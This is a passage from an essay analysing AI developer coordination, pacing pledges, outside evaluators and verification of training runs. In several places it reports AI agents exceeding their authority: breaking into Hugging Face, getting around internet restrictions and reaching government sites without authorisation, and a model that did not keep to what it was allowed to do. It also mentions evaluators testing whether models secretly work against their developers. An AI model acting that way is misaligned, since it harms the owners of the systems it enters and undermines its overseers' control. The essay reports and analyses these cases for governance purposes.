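- *i*ᵤ is how generous this user tends to be.
- *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint, which the software infers from their past ratings.
- *f*ₙ is the viewpoint that the note appeals to.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems once the formula has allowed for everything else.

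The software computes the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note appears if its *i*ₙ is high enough. In the version X first made public, the threshold was about 0.4.

For example, suppose *μ* is 0.3 and all users are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0. Ninety users have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. They rate two notes:

| | Rated helpful by the 90 | Rated helpful by the 10 | Simple average | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ |
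|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 20% | 92% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

Note A has the better average, but much of its support comes from people who share its viewpoint. The formula gives it 1.0 (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4) from the larger side and 0.2 (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4) from the smaller one. Its *i*ₙ of 0.3 is too low, so it stays hidden. Note B appears because both sides find it helpful. The real calculation also penalises large values to avoid reading too much into a few ratings.

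*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* cites research that found this kind of peer fact-checking effective at identifying poor information. But the method is slow, because enough people on both sides must rate a note before it appears, and posts spread fastest when they are new. If a note halves the later sharing of a post but appears after three quarters of the sharing has already happened, it prevents only an eighth of the total. Many notes never appear at all, and the method works least well on the most divisive claims, because accurate notes on them may look partisan to one side.

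X uses the formula to choose which notes to show, without staff approving each one. Meta began replacing its outside fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system in 2025. However, X gives up only limited power, because a note adds context to a post without removing it, and X can change the formula or shut the system down. Companies can also give up this decision easily, because they avoid the cost of professional fact-checkers and the blame for the fact-checkers' choices.

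### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have also invited the public to help write the rules for their models. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles. For this project, about 1,000 Americans used a website called Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's.

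Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It compared this model with one trained on a constitution that its staff had written. The two were about equally good at mathematics and understanding language, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

The project's results did not bind Anthropic. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the company used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it released. They place the project at about level 1 and say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would accept or reject them. It would have reached level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the results.

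In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams tried methods such as online deliberation and AI-assisted voting, and produced prototypes rather than rules. OpenAI had said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding.

In its 2025 collective alignment work, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from different countries to compare possible answers to contentious questions. It then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with. This had a more direct effect than the grants, but it was still at level 1 because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make.

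Meta has held Community Forums on AI with participants chosen to represent the public, and these also only inform the company. Its Oversight Board has more power, because Meta has to comply when the board rules on whether a particular post should stay up. Ovadya and colleagues rate those rulings level 4 and the board's advice on general policy level 1. The board is a small panel of experts and isn't designed to represent the public, so ordinary people have only an advisory role.

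Companies have good reasons to be cautious. One thousand Americans can't speak for everyone who uses Claude, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a badly informed or easily manipulated process can be risky. If these concerns are the real obstacle, companies should give these processes more authority as the tools improve, but better tools will make little difference if companies would rather keep control.

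### Why those in charge might keep control

The case for power as the main barrier starts with the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's argument, in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, that AI has moved economic power, and increasingly political power, from public to private hands. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

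Chesterman considers it a tragedy that interest in regulating AI is lowest among those with the most leverage over it and highest among those with the least. Companies want to release more powerful models, and most governments worry that strict rules would drive the industry elsewhere. A tool that helps the public agree doesn't change either motive.

Suppose a company expects a 60% chance that a public panel will choose the rule the company prefers, and a 40% chance that it will choose one that lowers profits by 10. A binding panel would cost the company 4 on average. An advisory panel would cost nothing, because the company could ignore its advice. If consulting the public earns goodwill worth 3, the company will accept a binding panel only if that earns goodwill worth more than 7. The advisory panel can make the company less willing to share power, because the company already gets some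 of the credit for doing so.

A company could still gain from a binding decision. Ovadya and colleagues argue that giving up some control may harm it less than complying with new regulations, being broken up or losing the public's trust. That argument is strongest where regulators or customers are a serious threat, which means that someone outside the company already has some power over it.

The other half of the case is that there may be no single collective good for a tool to find. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about whether AI policy should give priority to jobs, cheap access or safety:

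| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers** | Jobs | Access | Safety |
| **Students** | Access | Safety | Jobs |
| **Parents** | Safety | Jobs | Access |

Two of the three groups prefer jobs to cheap access, two prefer cheap access to safety, and two prefer safety to jobs. Whichever policy wins, a majority would rather have one of the others. If a chair holds a vote between two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so a chair who wants cheap access can get it by leaving it until last. The chair decides the outcome even if everyone votes honestly and knows all the others' preferences.

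In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), Farrell and Han argue that research on AI and democracy relies too much on an image of disinterested individuals who reason their way to agreement, when people usually take part in politics as members of groups that compete for power. Unlike a randomly chosen panel, which disperses after it meets, a union, party or movement lasts, so it can bargain, compromise and return to the same fight later. Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine something genuinely new, but they think deliberation can only supplement this competition between groups. As evidence, they mention French president Emmanuel Macron's citizens' assemblies, which appear not to have reduced discontent with democracy.

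Helping a group to cooperate also doesn't settle who should set its goals. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that people must set the goals for groups of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, and that whoever does so must answer to those the goals affect. Researchers can test whether a group of agents sticks to its goals, but not whether those goals are legitimate. Törnberg's argument applies equally to tools for the public. A facilitator could help a company's board make better decisions without giving customers, workers or neighbours any say in them.

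### When governments acted on what people agreed

The strongest counterexample is vTaiwan, a public consultation process that volunteers and officials in Taiwan started in the mid-2010s. It uses Polis, the website that Anthropic later used for its constitution. People submit short statements and vote to agree or disagree with other people's, but they can't reply, which leaves little room for arguments to escalate. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with support in every group.

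In 2015 participants in vTaiwan debated Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. They split into camps for and against the company, but both camps supported several conditions, including proper insurance and licensed drivers. Officials, taxi representatives and Uber then discussed the results at a meeting that anyone could watch online. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules for ride-hailing. Uber suspended its service in 2017, then resumed it with licensed drivers.

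This shows that a government can use a tool's results to regulate a powerful company that would have preferred other rules. But vTaiwan's results never bound the government, which could choose which issues to bring to the process and which recommendations to follow. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, it was an unusually influential case of level 1. The government also grew less interested in using it after the first few years.

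Another successful case involved an algorithm but hardly any technology for reaching agreement. Drawing on a book by David Robinson, Farrell and Han describe the long dispute over how the United States should allocate donated kidneys. An earlier proposal gave heavy weight to the extra years of life a transplant would bring, which disadvantaged older patients. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donors' families. After about ten years, they arrived at a formula that most of them could accept, and it went into use. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* says the whole process took 20 years and raises the possibility that AI could speed up such consultations.

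A machine might have sped up the process, since it could summarise thousands of comments in minutes. But Farrell and Han think the time was useful because the same people had to deal with each other repeatedly and came to share some understanding of the problem, even though their interests still differed. If they are right, a faster process might have produced an equally good formula that fewer people were willing to accept.

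The authorities in both cases needed an answer that rival groups would tolerate, and may have cared less about which answer it was. Ovadya and colleagues think companies have similar needs, because disputes between their stakeholders can leave them unable to act. A binding public process is therefore most plausible for questions such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, where a company is likely to offend someone whatever it does. It is much less plausible for questions such as when to release the next model, where the company has a strong preference and a lot of money at stake.

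## What developers and governments did when restraint was costly

A developer that delays a model loses sales and may lose its lead, so its delays are better evidence of its priorities than its public statements. The leading developers made several decisions about such delays between April 2025 and December 2026. If incentives are the main barrier, we would expect developers to drop their pledges when rivals advance, and to press on even when they can see a rival holding back. If the main barrier is a lack of coordination tools, we would expect them to hold back once they can see others doing so.

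| What a developer sees its rivals do | If incentives are the barrier | If tools are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Race | It races | It races |
| Nothing it can interpret | It races | It probably races |
| Hold back | It races | It holds back |

The two diagnoses clearly differ only in the last row. Both are consistent with a developer breaking a promise while its rivals are racing. If a developer stops while its rivals carry on, that fits neither diagnosis, so it probably had another reason, such as fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws.

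### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

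Suppose we score safeguards out of 10, and OpenAI's score 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 4, the clause could let OpenAI go down to 5. If a newcomer then releases one scoring 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. The least careful company would set OpenAI's limit, much as the least careful player does for everyone in Polborn's earlier model.

The clause doesn't show which game OpenAI is in, because it applies only when a rival is already being careless (the first row of the table). A developer in a stag hunt would want such a clause because it wants to be careful only if others are, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might write the same clause as an excuse.

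Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is better evidence for the view that incentives are the main limit. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

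That condition concerns how close the competitor is, regardless of its precautions. If two equally capable developers both adopted it, neither would have to pause, even if each could see that the other was taking every precaution. Still, Anthropic changed its policy when no rival was offering to pause with it. The change shows that Anthropic wanted to be free to keep going in a close race, but not that it would refuse a joint pause it could verify.

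### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had not used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

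OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later said the pause had seriously hurt the company's competitive position. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report on their statement, links the pause to a series of security failures. In one, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Webtekno adds that it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

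On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI made these costly decisions without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Neither diagnosis would lead us to expect this, but a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reasons to pause even if its rivals don't. Suppose a pause costs a developer 10 in lost sales. If it carries on, it faces a 10% chance of another break-in that would cost it 80 in damages and lost customers, and a 5% chance that an angry legislature will pass a law that costs it 100. If pausing removes both risks, the developer avoids an expected loss of 13, which is more than the 10 it loses in sales.

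An even simpler explanation for the shelved release is that GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a bad product as well as a dangerous one, because customers don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Commercial incentives and public safety would then both have been reasons not to release it.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic then made a decision that is harder to explain away. It postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He promised to extend it if Anthropic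 hadn't made enough progress on safety and security by January.

Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving models to work such as security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

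Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. He also thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. But UA.News points out that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei says will make up for some of the lost time.

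A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have delayed, so the delay counts against the simplest version of the incentive diagnosis. It also came two months after OpenAI paused and shelved a model, as we would expect if developers hold back when they see others do so. However, Amodei explained the delay as holding Anthropic to a higher standard of safety, rather than as a response to OpenAI.

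A reputation for caution may also have mattered to Anthropic as a newly listed company. It had raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market flotation in history. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't panic, though a few hours of trading can't show that they liked the decision.

Google's behaviour fits the incentive diagnosis better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a web article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's September pause was public by then, so Google may have pressed on while a rival held back.

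There are two reasons for caution, apart from the weakness of the source. OpenAI had stopped because its own agents misbehaved, and Google may have believed that its models were under better control. Also, Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the last of those releases, so Google couldn't have responded to it. If Anthropic wanted others to follow its example, it would have done better to announce the delay at the start.

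### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In his September essay Amodei proposed to make restraint visible first and then to coordinate it. His plan for pacing the frontier has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside teams with employee-like access check that each developer follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
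3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. An agreement under the second step might use checkpoints, where a developer would have to show that a model was safe in specific ways before advancing it beyond a certain level of capability.

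Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged on the same day, 12 September, that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, however, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

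These replies are weak evidence that developers would give up any of their lead, because accepting evaluators doesn't slow them down. The second step would require that sacrifice, and nobody could take it alone. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would leave much of the race intact, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

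The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to the third step, both rejected the slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as a Cold War playbook. China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country while both sides slowed down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government that expects a slowdown to preserve its rival's lead has an incentive to refuse, even if it could verify every detail.

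### What developers would do alone and together

In November Anthropic unilaterally committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. This wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would total 360 to 540 days.

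We would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 days from a company that wants restraint but fears falling behind its rivals. The gap fits either diagnosis, incentives or missing coordination tools, because a law would both deter cheating and reassure Anthropic about its rivals.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If Amodei said yes, Anthropic would be claiming the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, who prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Mowshowitz suspects he would say no, since Amodei also cites AI's benefits and believes it can be built safely. In that case, the obstacle to a full pause would be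 disagreement about whether it is a good idea.

The clearest sign of a missing coordination tool comes from OpenAI. In their statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies could loosen these limits as they grew more confident in their safety methods, but they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. Common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind.

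Such a scheme needs a measure of capability that works for every company. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Even two developers that wanted the same limit would therefore struggle to define it.

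A company that didn't want a limit could also accept one that nobody can measure. Webtekno notes that Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, proposed no way to enforce theirs. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry. The article predicts that the company will find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree.

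### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun the first of Amodei's steps. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. The team has six researchers, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which is information a worried rival would want.

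OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
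- Transluce is the fourth.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks these are good choices but argues that the terms give less access than Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

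The agreements are also poorly suited to a pause. They cover how well OpenAI's models behave, but a rival deciding whether to wait would need to know whether OpenAI had stopped training. An evaluator who studies one training run can't rule out that OpenAI is conducting another. Developers therefore still can't see each other holding back, which is the condition in the last row of the table.

Developers have resisted some kinds of openness. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving both companies at once. Anthropic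 replied that the claim didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Companies may be responding to incentives, wanting credit for openness without the embarrassment, or they may lack tools such as confidential monitoring, which is supposed to let them share information without exposing trade secrets. The reports might eventually show which explanation is right. If companies remove technical details but leave the bad news in, they were probably protecting trade secrets.

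OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that appears as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed Balesni's account of a climate of fear. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

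More than 100 researchers and other specialists had anticipated some of these problems in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company they examine, and no payment that depends on their findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like ordinary contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

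### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, watching for dangers such as help with biological weapons or unintended hacking. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the evaluators' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

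The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models.

All six companies could therefore sign without giving up any speed, and several had already promised something similar. Their agreement is weak evidence about whether they would slow down together, and fear of regulation could explain it just as well. In June the Trump administration had set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards self-policing. A company might sign in the hope of preventing a strict law, or because it wanted a law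 and the accord was all it could get.

The accord did lead to some further action. Officials met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for keeping its models out of systems they shouldn't enter. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held board committee meetings by then.

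These dates are a modest coordination tool. If one company hires an auditor and another doesn't, the difference will be easy to see, and the second may have to explain itself to customers and reporters. If most companies meet the deadlines without any threat of punishment, that will be only weak evidence that shared, visible commitments can work, because hiring an auditor is much cheaper than delaying a model.

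### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that the two governments then agreed to discuss the technology's risks and benefits again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were establishing the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

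Neither the American nor the Chinese government promised to slow down, and both would want an incident channel even if they intended to race. If an American company's agents escaped and shut down a Chinese port, a quick call could help China recognise the accident and refrain from retaliating, which would benefit both countries. The channel therefore shows that rivals will build a tool that serves them both, but not that they would use one to restrain themselves.

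The rivalry continued during the talks. In October the US Department of Energy announced that federal civilian agencies had to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order came from the Department of Homeland Security, which cited data security and other risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could give each government some evidence of how careful the other is, though a government can describe good practice without following it.

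## What each view tells researchers to build, regulate and measure

People who want to make AI more beneficial have to decide what to work on before anyone has settled what the main barrier is. Those who blame incentives will look for ways to make careless choices less profitable, while those who blame missing tools will look for ways to help people learn what others want and check what others do.

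Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, make a similar distinction in a chapter about people who work with AI agents. Drivers have to coordinate on which side of the road to use, but they also need a reason to stay there when crossing over would let them overtake. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest algorithms for the coordination problem and contracts to align incentives.

### Insurance that puts a price on risk

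Liability, compulsory insurance, taxes and prizes all change what a developer gains by being careful. The safeguard in the earlier example costs 0.5 and makes an accident that would do 100 of damage one percentage point less likely. A developer worth only 10 wouldn't buy it even if the law made the developer liable for all the damage, because the developer could pay at most 10.

Compulsory insurance can fix this. Suppose the developer must have insurance that covers 100 of damage before releasing a model, and the safeguard lowers the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. An insurer that charges exactly its expected loss will set the premium at 3 without the safeguard and 2 with it. The safeguard costs 0.5 and lowers the premium by 1, so the developer buys it.

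The insurer must be able to verify that the safeguard is in place. Otherwise it will charge careful developers the same premium as everyone else. It therefore needs inspectors and reliable tests, as a rival does before agreeing to a pause.

The cover must also be large enough. If insurers will pay out no more than 40, the safeguard lowers the premium by only 0.4, and the developer is better off without it. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so insurance is best suited to serious but limited accidents. Yet *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that rare catastrophes are the danger developers will neglect.

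A tax doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay for a disaster. If a regulator charged 1 for each percentage point of risk, the developer would again save 1 by spending 0.5 to cut the risk by one point. But the regulator would have to measure the risk, and informed people's estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than one percentage point.

A prize can reward something easier to observe, such as a developer adopting a particular safety measure. In the earlier example of free-riding, a measure cost a developer 3 and was worth 2 to each of two developers. A prize of 1.5 would leave a developer 0.5 better off for adopting it, whatever the other did. But the sponsor would have to know which measures deserved a prize.

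### Finding out what people need

The other programme includes mediators, verification and preference elicitation, which means getting people or their AI agents to reveal what they want and how much. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a related method for AI agents that share a budget. An AI model estimates how much each task would improve with more money, and a conventional algorithm uses the estimates to divide the budget. In an experiment they report, projects kept more of their quality this way than when an AI model divided the money directly, especially when budgets were tight and projects were complex.

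A developer could use the same method to plan its safety tests. Suppose it has four units of computing time to divide between two teams, and the tests would be worth this much:

| Units of computing time | Tests for hacking ability | Tests for help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 |

An equal split is worth 17. The algorithm would find that one unit for hacking and three for weapons is worth 18.

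But if each team wants as much computing time as possible, the hacking team could double every figure it reports. The algorithm would then choose the equal split, giving the hacking team an extra unit of computing time while the company lost 1 unit of value. The method works only if people have a reason to report honestly, just as insurance works only if the insurer has good information.

### Checking a training run through its chips

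A developer that agrees to pause needs a way to show that it has stopped training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed using the chips themselves. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind. The method would work like this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip stores a short fingerprint of the snapshot, which doesn't reveal the weights.
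2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which recorded run each fingerprint came from.
5. On computers that both sides trust, inspectors repeat short stretches of the run and check that they get the recorded weights.
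6. Governments track the sale of advanced chips, so that inspectors know which chips exist.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them to train a model during a pause. A chip picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of the 2,000. If every chip in the secret run has stored a fingerprint, inspectors who check 150 random chips have about a 95% chance of catching the run. If the run used only 200 chips, they would need to check about 1,500 for the same chance. The method therefore works best on large training runs, which are also the main concern during a pause.

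It would miss training on unregistered chips. It also couldn't stop a developer from using the pause to invent better algorithms, which might need few chips. Reinforcement learning could also be hard to detect, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which can look like ordinary customer use. Inspectors might therefore have to check how a developer uses its models as well as how it trains them.

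The method doesn't seem ready for a treaty in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July, said the world still lacked the tools to pace AI. In March, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, had called for more investment in hardware governance and monitoring.

Specialists also disagree about how promising such hardware is. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research on AI safety and security. Monitoring and verification built into hardware ranked 49th of the 76 areas with enough ratings, and was among the ten they disagreed about most. However, the survey described this area mainly as a way to catch theft and tampering, so they might rate its use in a treaty differently.

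Politics is also an obstacle. Chatham House reports that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Fingerprints would keep most of that information private, but the fifth step would still require a developer to bring weights and data to a shared facility.

### Rules and meetings

People who blame incentives tend to favour regulating with fines, limits on the resources developers can use, and changes to market structure. A large enough fine for carelessness makes care more attractive, but the effects of the other two are harder to predict. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a limit on resources can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms compete, and the best number of firms differs from model to model.

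People who blame missing coordination tools put more hope in bodies that gather information and bring the parties together. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the meeting drew on the first report of a new international scientific panel. If such a panel persuaded governments that racing was more dangerous than they had thought, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if it could not punish them.

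Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that meetings will be enough. They think the main players' interests are too far apart for better summits or clearer principles to bring them together. Chatham House lists several things that international bodies lack:

- **Enforcement:** the UN generally can't override a country's wishes on technology.
- **Speed and expertise:** the UN can't keep up with technical advances, and spending cuts have made this worse.
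- **A way around reluctant members:** the UN works by consensus, so negotiators risk settling for whatever the least willing country will accept.
- **Agreed facts:** countries can't enforce an agreement if they are always disputing whether someone has broken it.

Most national regulators also lack the computers, staff and legal powers to test advanced models independently, so they rely on what developers choose to tell them. The UK government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

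Wilkinson and colleagues present all this as a problem of conflicting interests, but their list includes expertise and agreed facts, which are coordination tools. This suggests that both barriers matter. An international body with inspectors could help rivals in a stag hunt even if it had no power to punish. A body with legal powers would still need inspectors to find out whom to punish.

They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become too damaging. The Chernobyl disaster led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks. They want governments to prepare agreements in advance, with parts that negotiators can combine to suit the crisis. Chatham House adds that these agreements should be able to use existing means of enforcement, so that nobody has to create new ones in an emergency.

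The preparation seems worthwhile even if the prediction is wrong. The prediction is hard to test. In the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, companies paused some work and signed a voluntary accord, but governments agreed to no binding international limits. Someone who believes the crisis theory can always reply that the harm was too small to prompt such limits.

### Audits that do both

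A compulsory audit gives outsiders information and the developer an incentive to behave well. In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting.

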